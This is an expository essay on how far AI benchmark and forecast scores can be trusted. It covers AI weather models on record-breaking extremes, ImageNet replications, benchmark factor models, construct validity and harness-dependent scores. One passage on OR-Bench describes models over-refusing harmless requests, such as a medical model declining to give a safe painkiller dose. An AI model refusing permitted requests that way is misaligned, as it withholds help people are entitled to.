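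That is an impressive result for a climate-like task, and a simple baseline would not have produced it in 1970, because global temperature had hardly risen for the previous thirty years. But the 17 projections are far from independent tests. They all describe one planet during one steady rise in temperature, so a model could pass by getting a single number roughly right. They also cover only the global average, so they support using such models to estimate how much the planet will warm, but give little support to a probability for how hot London's hottest day will be in 2080.

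### Weather models without physical equations

Since about 2022, engineers have built weather models that contain no explicit physical equations. They train a neural network on about forty years of past weather until it can take the state of the atmosphere and give a good estimate of its state some hours later. Repeating this step produces a forecast for several days, which takes minutes on one processor. Judged by how well they represent the workings of the system they predict, these models do far worse than the Freshman's pond equation.

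These models nevertheless forecast very well. Wessel and colleagues tested two ensembles of this kind from Google, GenCast and WeatherNext 2. For temperature three days ahead, GenCast's CRPS was 17% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's was 25% better. Both also beat ECMWF's ensemble after statistical correction. This strongly supports judging models by their record in weather-like tasks, since nobody could have predicted the result by comparing the models' equations with the atmosphere's.

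These models depend on physics indirectly. They learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a physical model, and most of them also take their starting states from a physical model. But they don't contain explicit equations of motion, so before testing there is less reason to expect them to cope with weather unlike anything in their training data. This makes them a good test of whether a model's record can justify relying on it in new conditions.

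### Tests on record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at some place passed the highest or lowest value for that month in 1979–2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them in neighbouring places on the same day. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. The AI models did better over all days together at nearly every lead time, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature, but the physical forecast did better on the records at almost every lead time.

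The AI models predicted too few record-breaking events and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. Zhang explains in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behave as if their forecasts were capped at the extremes in their training data.

Several groups reply that the test was unfair. Engineers trained these AI models to give a single number near the middle of the possible outcomes. GraphCast minimises squared error, which leads it towards the average, while Pangu-Weather and FuXi minimise absolute error, which leads them towards the median. Suppose the record is 40°C and a day's high is equally likely to be 37, 39, 41 or 43°C. By either measure, no forecast is better than 40°C. If an evaluator later looks only at such days that broke the record, that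 forecast will be 2°C too low on average, and 3°C too low on days that broke it by at least 3°C. The error grows with the margin even though the forecast used the exact probabilities. Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also testing days on which the forecast exceeded the record, and the physical model was still more accurate.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that which model performs best depends strongly on the score. Physical models usually lead when evaluators look only at extremes that happened, while AI models usually lead when false alarms count more heavily than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates every model's forecasts in the same way, then finds GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, even at record-level thresholds.

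Ensembles avoid the problem with single forecasts, because they can give a record a probability without predicting it as the most likely outcome. Wessel and colleagues tested how well ensembles predicted heat in 2022 that broke the records of 1979–2017. The first two columns of figures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers the whole range of lead times:

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF | Records observed for each one forecast | Records hotter than every run |
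|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles assigned roughly the right total probability to records. The corrected ECMWF ensemble predicted too many records, whereas the raw one predicted too few. The correction uses a bell curve, which suited ordinary temperatures but gave too much probability to record heat.

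The records in this test ended in 2017, but Google trained WeatherNext 2 on data up to 2021, so its training data may have included similar heat. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, used records up to the end of 2021. They also set thresholds beyond those records, by up to two standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes. They scored the forecasts for every day, so that false alarms counted as well as misses. For heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat ECMWF's by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at the highest threshold.

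Those last figures are less impressive than they look. Only 28 cases passed the furthest threshold, and some were probably from the same heatwave. On those cases, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than ECMWF's. They scored better overall because ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Part of that excess may come from defining the records with ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of ECMWF's forecast model. For cold, all four AI ensembles did better than ECMWF's on the extreme events themselves. For wind, a small version of GenCast was 29% worse than ECMWF's ensemble even at the old record.

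The data used to check forecasts also come partly from models. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, the AI models had smaller errors on temperature records when checked against ERA5, but the physical model had smaller errors when checked against ECMWF's own starting states. The physical model predicted the strength of record winds better with either dataset. Wessel and colleagues confirmed their heat results with measurements from weather stations, which makes their finding more secure.

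### How far a good record reaches

Tropical cyclone forecasts show that a model can be reliable for one purpose and not for another. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared ensembles on 178 storms. For 41 storms in 2025 whose tracks they could score, WeatherNext 2 predicted the location better than ECMWF's ensemble about 90% of the time. But the same runs tended to underestimate peak winds, while ECMWF's peak winds were within 10% of the reference on average. An official deciding which stretch of coast to evacuate therefore has good reason to use WeatherNext 2, but an insurer estimating wind damage shouldn't take its wind speeds at face value.

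A model meant for forecasting extremes also has to be tested on extremes, because its record in ordinary weather is a poor guide to how well or badly it will handle them. Two of the AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested were about 19% worse than ECMWF's on wind in general two days ahead, but better on record-breaking winds.

Passing that test doesn't show that a model can forecast weather unlike any in its training data. London first reached 40°C in July 2022, but such heat is common elsewhere, and the AI models trained on data from the whole planet. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physical models on typhoon tracks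 overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse than they did on storms that turned abruptly, which are rare everywhere. Pangu-Weather gives single forecasts, so a newer ensemble model might do better.

A good record therefore supports extrapolation only as far as the new case resembles cases the model has already handled, and somebody has to judge the resemblance. Software can help. Thompson and Smith's forecasting systems show a "purple light" when the model enters conditions it has never explored, so the user knows not to read the forecast in the usual way.

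Physical equations can justify trusting a model somewhat beyond its forecasting record, because energy will still be conserved in 2080. But physical climate models also use simplified formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes. Modellers tuned these formulas to the present climate, and they may not hold in a warmer one. A hospital preparing for record heat next week can rely on an AI ensemble that has predicted hundreds of record highs, but no model has an archive of forecasts for a climate as warm as planners expect in the 2080s.

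## The case that benchmark scores can predict performance elsewhere

Unlike climate modellers, people who test AI systems can collect thousands of outcomes in an afternoon. Predicting how a system will do on more questions of the same kind is like forecasting the weather, and statisticians can say how accurate the prediction will be. Prediction is harder when the new questions come from a different source. Many machine learning researchers think scores are still informative in that case, and they have a good deal of evidence, much of it from image recognition.

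### What the statistics guarantee

Developers usually keep some examples out of training and score the finished system on them, a procedure that Freiesleben and Zezulka call the holdout method. When the three conditions for a good estimate hold (independence from the system, random draws from one population, and enough items), the 95% margin of error for a score p on n items is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

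For a score of 80% on 500 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 3.5 percentage points. The tester can therefore claim that the system would answer between 76.5% and 83.5% of all such questions correctly. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

This calculation does not depend on how the system works. A tester needs to know where the questions came from, but does not need a theory of what happens inside a language model. The Freshman Apprentice, by contrast, had to assume that his equation resembled the pond's true law.

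The conditions can also be only partly met. Suppose the 500 questions cover 50 legal documents, with ten questions on each, and a system that misreads a document tends to get several questions about it wrong. If the correlation between two answers about the same document is 0.3, the margin of error grows from 3.5 points to about 6.7.

The test is no longer independent of the system when developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions, each of which would score 80% in the long run, and publishes only the best result. If the versions' errors are unrelated, that result will typically be about 84.5%. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of versions. A margin of about 8 points is wide enough to cover 10,000 versions at once, provided that the developer fixed the list of versions before seeing any scores. Developers who use earlier scores to design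 each version need a wider margin. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that such adaptation does not always invalidate the estimate, but may require a much larger test.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

For about a decade, the leading benchmark in image recognition was a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 classes. Researchers tuned their programs on the same test images year after year, so the scores might have come to reflect how well the programs fit those particular images.

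In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to build the original ImageNet test set as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period, hired workers through the same online service to check the labels, and assembled 10,000 new test images. They then tested dozens of existing classifiers on them.

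The programs' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one dropped from 83% to 72%. Chance could not explain drops this large, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point.

The remaining suspects were adaptation to the old images and some difference between the old population of images and the new one. If adaptation were the main cause, the later programs should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. In fact they lost slightly less. The results fitted a line:

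new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, they recovered the old scores almost exactly. A benchmark's difficulty thus depends on small decisions about which items to keep. Shirali and Hardt reach a similar view in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*. They recreated ImageNet from another source, and programs trained on ImageNet also did much worse on the new version. They argue that ImageNet's makers favoured stereotypical pictures because they looked at the pictures when selecting them.

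The programs ranked in almost the same order on both tests. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 contest, came 64th on each. The program that had led the old test fell to third, but it had been only 0.4 points ahead of the program in fourth, and both scored 72.2% on the new images. The old ranking therefore predicted which of two programs would do better when they were several points apart, but was little help when they were nearly level.

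Rankings carry over better than absolute scores partly because an unusually hard set of questions lowers every system's score. Statisticians can use this to compare two systems more precisely than they can measure either one. If two systems each score about 80% on separate sets of 500 questions, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 5 points. If they answer the same 500 questions, and exactly one of them is right on 6% of the questions, the margin is about 2 points.

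### Accuracy on the line

The new ImageNet test differed only slightly from the old one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined larger changes by scoring each of more than 3,000 trained models on data like its training data and again on data from elsewhere.

Existing theory gave little reason to expect a regular pattern. Under that theory, a model's accuracy on two populations can differ by at most a certain measure of the distance between them. If that distance is 0.4, a model that scores 80% on one population could score anything from 40% to 100% on the other. But in most of the experiments, models that had the same score on one population had very similar scores on the other, and the results lay close to a line.

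The line becomes straight on the probit scale, which expresses each accuracy as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose new data lowers every model's score by half a standard deviation on this scale. A model at 80% then falls to 63%, while a model at 95% falls only to 87%. This would explain why the better models lost less on the rebuilt ImageNet. A tester who fits the line to models scored on both tests can also use it to predict another model's new score from its old one.

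For the 219 models tested on both the original ImageNet test and the rebuilt one, a line fitted to the two sets of scores accounted for 99.6% of the variance in the new scores. For 162 models that classified satellite photographs, where the new data came from later years, the figure was 98.4%. The fit was looser for models that identified animals in pictures from automatic cameras at new sites. It was 88% for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for the others. The two groups followed different lines, so using one group's line to predict the other's scores would produce systematic errors.

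In one medical task, detecting tumours in images of breast cancer tissue, models' accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had no reliable linear relationship with their accuracy at a new hospital. Among models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals' images, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than chance. The new hospital stained and photographed its samples differently. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, but shrank when they artificially altered the training images. A hospital could not have told from the 95% score which of these models would work, a problem known as underspecification.

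Some artificial changes, such as adding random noise to the pictures, also broke the linear pattern. Miller and colleagues propose a simple mathematical model in which the pattern holds or fails depending on how the change affects the correlations within the data. The model accounts for the noise result, but a hospital can't use it to predict which kind of change it will face.

### Designs that keep their order

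The strongest result on rankings comes from *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), a dataset built to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. Salaudeen and Hardt chose 1,000 classes that ImageNet does not contain and selected web images for them by caption, with no human checking the labels. They then trained nine well-known image recognition models, from AlexNet onwards, from scratch on the new data. They gave every model design the same limited tuning budget to avoid steering the results towards the known ImageNet ranking.

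The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were lower, about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85%, partly because many of the labels were wrong. But the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and across all nine designs, the correlation between accuracy relative to AlexNet on one dataset and on the other was 0.99.

Salaudeen and Hardt trained every program afresh on the new data, so their experiment compares designs rather than finished programs. It is good evidence for a researcher deciding which design to develop, but a hospital buying an already trained program needs a different kind of evidence. Salaudeen and Hardt make a similar distinction, and warn against assuming that stable rankings make a benchmark a valid measure of what a model can do.

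The nine designs were also famous, and researchers had adopted them widely because they worked. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) describes a less favourable sample of 500 randomly chosen designs. Those that did well on ImageNet also did well on pictures of insects, but they tended to do badly on a dataset called Powerline, where choosing a design by its ImageNet score would have been worse than choosing at random.

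Even when models rank in the same order on a benchmark and elsewhere, the gains elsewhere may be too small to matter. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) compares accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on datasets from practical applications. Among designs later than VGG (2014), a ten-point gain on ImageNet generally came with a gain of less than half a point on the practical task. The two exceptions were wildlife photographs, where the gain was 1.1 points, and microscope images of proteins, where it was 2.9.

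A benchmark also becomes less informative as the best models approach the maximum score. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports more careful labels for the ImageNet test images. Scores on the old labels predicted accuracy on the new ones well for the weaker half of the models, but less well for the strongest. Among those, a higher score could partly mean that a model had learned to reproduce the old labels' mistakes.

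### Common factors

Language models take many different benchmarks, and their scores tend to rise together. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at law and programming too. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in human test results over a century ago and explained it by a general ability that contributes to every test. The simplest version of that explanation is

score = benchmark's average + (weight × general ability) + remainder

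where the weight is how strongly the benchmark depends on the general ability. If the remainders are small, an analyst who has estimated a model's general ability from ten benchmarks can predict its score on an eleventh that it has not taken.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto developed this idea in 2024 as observational scaling laws. Earlier scaling laws predicted a model's performance from its size and the computing used to train it, which usually meant training a series of models. Ruan and colleagues instead used the published scores of existing models, and found that three factors accounted for about 97% of the variance across a set of standard benchmarks. They then fitted curves relating these factors to performance on harder tasks, and used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do.

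Epoch AI, a research organisation, now applies a similar idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI systems on a single scale. Its statistical model assigns each system an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope that measures how sharply scores rise with ability. Analysts can use the index to compare two systems that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as scores from enough other systems link the benchmarks.

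The share of variance explained depends on which models are in the sample, so a large share is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the general ability contributes a standard deviation of 15 points to scores on some benchmark, and everything specific to that benchmark contributes 5. The general ability then explains 225/250, or 90%, of the variance. If the sample includes only the leading models, whose general abilities are so similar that they contribute a standard deviation of 3 points, the share falls to 9/34, or about 26%, on the same benchmark. A single index is therefore much more reliable for separating this year's models from those of three years ago than for choosing between this year's best two, which is the problem a buyer usually faces.

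The factors may also change as developers build new kinds of model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that two analyses of language models published a short time apart found different factors because the later one included newer models. In their own results, knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while scores for logical and quantitative reasoning rose when developers trained models to work through a problem in steps before answering. Small models trained this way scored well on reasoning but relatively low on knowledge. If most models in a sample improve mainly by getting larger, knowledge and reasoning will look like one ability until developers improve one of them separately.

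### Ability and difficulty, one task at a time

An average score also says nothing about which tasks a system will fail. Designers of educational tests have long handled this with item response theory, which gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a system's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. A system with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on a task of difficulty 4.

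This explains how a system's score can fall sharply even though the system hasn't changed. On a benchmark split evenly between those two kinds of task, the system would score about 42%. A company whose work is 90% easy tasks and 10% hard ones should expect 67%. The benchmark score alone would have misled the company, but it could predict the right figure from the system's underlying ability if the formula is correct and the difficulty of its tasks is known.

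Test designers normally estimate a question's difficulty from the results of many people who have already answered it, so they cannot estimate the difficulty of a new question. Zhou and colleagues propose rating the task itself, and wrote instructions for scoring any written question from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people believe. They had the language model GPT-4o use these instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people agreed on for a sample of the questions.

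Zhou and colleagues then estimated 18 abilities for each of 15 language models. A model's ability in natural science, for instance, is the level of natural science demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions where no other demand is higher than that one. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had a natural science ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of these questions correctly. They note that adding many more of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40% without changing the ability estimate.

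Measuring abilities separately can also correct a mistake that comes from using a single index. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so the logistic formula applied to the averages gives a 73% chance of success. But the task needs a 4 in the second ability, where the system has only a 2. The same formula applied to that ability alone gives 12%.

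### How well the ratings predict new tasks

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each language model. Each program estimates the probability that its model will answer a question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these programs with two methods that predict success from the question's text. One fine-tunes a language model, and the other uses a numerical summary of the words.

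They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Take one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, both at random. The AUROC is the chance that the method gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A method that knows only the model's average accuracy also scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same probability. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

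| Method | Questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned language model. They were more useful on benchmarks that were new to the method, where they still sorted about three in four pairs correctly. Their probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. So the method is better at estimating how many questions in a large batch a model will get right than at predicting which ones.

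Its predictions worsened most for models trained to reason in steps. The AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection had too few questions hard enough for the strongest models to fail, and that its 63 tasks left many combinations of demands untested. This matters for current systems because they are stronger than any of the 15 models and nearly all of them reason in steps.

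Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the method, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on unfamiliar tasks. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models, and they apply to familiar tasks. An AUROC also differs from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that turn out right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate, with an AUROC of only 0.5.

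### Whether this evidence reaches beyond tests

Most of this evidence shows that one set of test scores can predict another. Sceptics can fairly object that people buy AI systems for work other than taking tests. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more general point that predictions about modern AI systems typically hold only within closely related settings, whereas the gravity measured on Earth also keeps the Moon in orbit.

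The objection resembles the one about climate models that share a fault. If a system scores 20 points higher on every benchmark than it would in use, because the questions are complete and nobody is trying to cheat the system, comparing benchmarks will never reveal the difference. Rankings would stay the same if every system gained the same 20 points, but they might change if some developers had trained much harder than others on questions that look like tests.

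Some of the data in these experiments came from practical work. Conservationists' cameras took the wildlife pictures, and hospitals prepared the tissue samples. These cases show that a score can predict performance on real data very well, but the tumour models show that it can also fail completely.

The rating method is another answer, since it applies to any written task. A shop could rate its own refund requests the way exam questions are rated, predict which ones a system would mishandle, and send those to its staff. It is unknown whether this would work for long exchanges with customers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection contains few tasks involving interaction or decisions that depend on earlier steps.

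The most secure answer relies on the holdout guarantee, which applies to any population that a tester can sample. The shop could pick 500 of last month's refund requests at random, run the system on copies of them without letting it move any money, and ask experienced staff to judge the results. If the system handles 80% of them properly, the shop can expect that it would have handled between 76.5% and 83.5% of all last month's requests properly, by the same standard of judgement. The shop could still use public benchmarks to help choose two or three systems for such a trial. But a trial on stored requests cannot include customers' replies to the system's questions, and customers who learn that a machine decides on refunds may start sending different requests.

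## The case that each prediction from a score needs its own argument

Suppose a health service wants a language model to answer patients' questions on its website. The developer reports that the model got 90% of 1,000 medical licensing examination questions right, and the health service would like to conclude that the model will give patients safe advice. Many researchers who study testing think a score can support such a conclusion only if someone has stated and checked the assumptions that link the two. A different conclusion from the same score needs different assumptions.

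### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because nobody can directly observe many of the things they test for, such as intelligence and personality. They call what a test is supposed to measure its construct. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct.

On one account, a test is valid if the construct it is meant to measure exists and differences in that construct cause differences in scores, as heat moves the mercury in a thermometer. The educational researcher Michael Kane instead treats validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score. A driving theory test can be good evidence that a learner knows the road signs but poor evidence that she can park. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two accounts compatible, but build on Kane's because they want to know what people may infer from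 a benchmark.

They take a procedure from educational testing. The evaluator states the intended conclusion exactly, lists conditions under which the score would imply it, and gathers evidence for and against each condition. She then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports and repeats the steps. For the ImageNet photographs, this leads them to give up predicting a program's accuracy on other pictures and predict only which programs will do better.

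Following Kane, they compare the steps of an argument to the spans of a bridge, which is useless if one span fails. If the health service were 90% sure of each of four steps, and its doubts about them were independent, it could be only about 66% sure that all four hold. The evaluator should therefore find and work on the weakest step.

### From an examination to a patient

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five kinds of inference. Four of them lead from the examination score to a decision to put the model online:

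| Inference | What the health service would conclude | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would get about 90% of further questions from these examinations right | The questions are independent of the model, come from one population at random, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other medical tests | Its performance holds up on related questions from other sources, and the score is informative about results under other marking schemes |
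| Conceptualization | It is good at advising patients | The questions capture what advising involves, cover the relevant kinds of case, and earn marks for what makes advice good |
| Decision | It should answer patients | The decision rule reflects the value of good and bad outcomes, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful effects on the wider system |

If the conditions for generalization hold, a score on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The main threat to those conditions is that exam questions circulate online with their answers, so the developer may have trained the model on some of them.

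A prediction from a score can fail even when the score was accurate. The model might do worse on another country's examinations, or when it has to write an answer instead of choosing from a list. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites an older hospital program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in internal checks but later missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

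Conceptualization is the weakest step in this example. An examination question gives the relevant facts, whereas a patient may ask about a sore arm and not mention the chest pain. Psychologists would say that the examination underrepresents the construct, because it leaves out the work of finding out what is wrong. It may also reward irrelevant skills, such as guessing which option an examiner favours.

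The marking matters too, because an examination usually treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose one in 20 of this model's wrong answers would be dangerous to a patient. Suppose also that a rival gets only 85% of the questions right, but one in 100 of its wrong answers would be dangerous. If these rates held for 10,000 patients a day, the first model would give 50 dangerous answers a day and the rival 15.

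Even a model that gives good advice on average may be the wrong choice. An accuracy of 90% could mean 95% for four-fifths of patients and 70% for the rest, perhaps those writing in a second language. Patients might also stop seeing their doctors. Mondal and Bhardwaj list a healthcare program that chose patients by expected cost instead of medical need, and so enrolled too few Black patients. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a sound interpretation of a score does not by itself justify using the score to make a decision, and that a bad use does not show the interpretation was wrong.

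### When a low score might show a limit

The remaining inference, called predictability, starts from low scores. If every model did badly at recognising heart attacks from patients' written messages, the health service might conclude that nobody could do better. That conclusion requires two further conditions. The models must be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible one, and the data must include the relevant facts.

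Freiesleben and Zezulka test this inference on the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds from surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the best model scored 0.23 for household material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for job loss.

These results don't show that lives are inherently unpredictable. The dataset had 12,942 variables, about three for every family, so the models may have had too few families to learn from. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and found that one girl whose grades were better than predicted had strong support outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. Other researchers have reached 0.53 on the same scale when predicting the hourly wages of people in their forties. Freiesleben and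 Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups. Similarly, a heart attack that no model can recognise from a patient's message might be easy to recognise after one more question.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well the makers of language-model benchmarks defend such inferences in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. About 78% of these papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 48% of the definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", to be contested. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured.

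Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Some evidence that the benchmark measured its construct appeared in 53% of the papers, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. These figures are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. The review excluded benchmarks that companies had released without peer review.

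Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of borrowed questions with a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the questions don't test how well a model calculates with awkward numbers. Medical examiners may similarly choose cases with one clearly best answer.

The review shows that many benchmark makers don't defend their claims, but those claims could still be true. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for evidence in the scores themselves, using two checks adapted from psychology. Tests of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity).

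Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks under four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

Benchmarks for the same capability mostly ranked the models in similar orders, but so did benchmarks for different capabilities. Desai and colleagues also predicted which questions each model would get right. For each pair of benchmarks, they gave every model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities raised the AUROC by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. A reasoning benchmark was therefore no easier to tell apart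 from a knowledge benchmark than from another reasoning benchmark.

Rankings from the safety benchmarks agreed much less. Benchmarks within the same group, such as bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Desai and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things. But a buyer can't assume that a model with a good score on one bias benchmark would do well on another.

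BBQ seems to be mislabelled as a bias benchmark. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model could choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

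How a benchmark is marked can matter more than what it tests. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks marked by another language model produced similar rankings. Once they accounted for this, testing the same concept no longer made two benchmarks' rankings more alike.

OR-Bench, which measures how often models turn down harmless requests (over-refusal), was among the benchmarks that passed. Its ranking agreed far better with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so both kinds of refusal need testing. A cautious medical model, for example, might refuse to tell a patient the highest safe dose of a painkiller.

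The overlap between capabilities partly helps prediction. It fits the general ability described in the previous section, which Desai and colleagues did not try to remove from their comparisons. If the examination score mostly reflects that ability, it may predict the model's scores on many other tests, including non-medical ones, but it is weak evidence that the model has any particular skill with patients.

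### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same score can also behave differently in new conditions. The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). Training is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but have learned different rules.

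Suppose examiners mention a patient's recent trip abroad only when it explains the illness. One model learns which diseases are common where, while another learns that whenever a question mentions travel, the answer is a tropical disease. Both get every such question right, so more questions from the same examiners would not tell them apart. But a patient with an ordinary cold who mentions a holiday in Kenya would get sensible advice from the first model and a false alarm from the second. The same problem arose with the simple machine in an earlier section, where many combinations of efficiency and error fitted the measurements equally well.

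The tumour detectors that Miller and colleagues tested in 2021, described in the previous section, are a real example. Some had probably learned rules that depended on how the familiar hospitals stained their samples, and such rules fail where the staining differs.

Even a health service that buys a single finished model has to find out which rules that model learned, and it can't learn this from the examination score. It has to check again after each update, since a retrained model may keep the same score but follow different rules.

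### One model, several scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, manages its memory and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one OpenAI model under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

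| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model can thus score anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The 99.9% is about thirteen times Sol's score, but Astra's best score on the Standard harness was 62.7%, about eight times Sol's.

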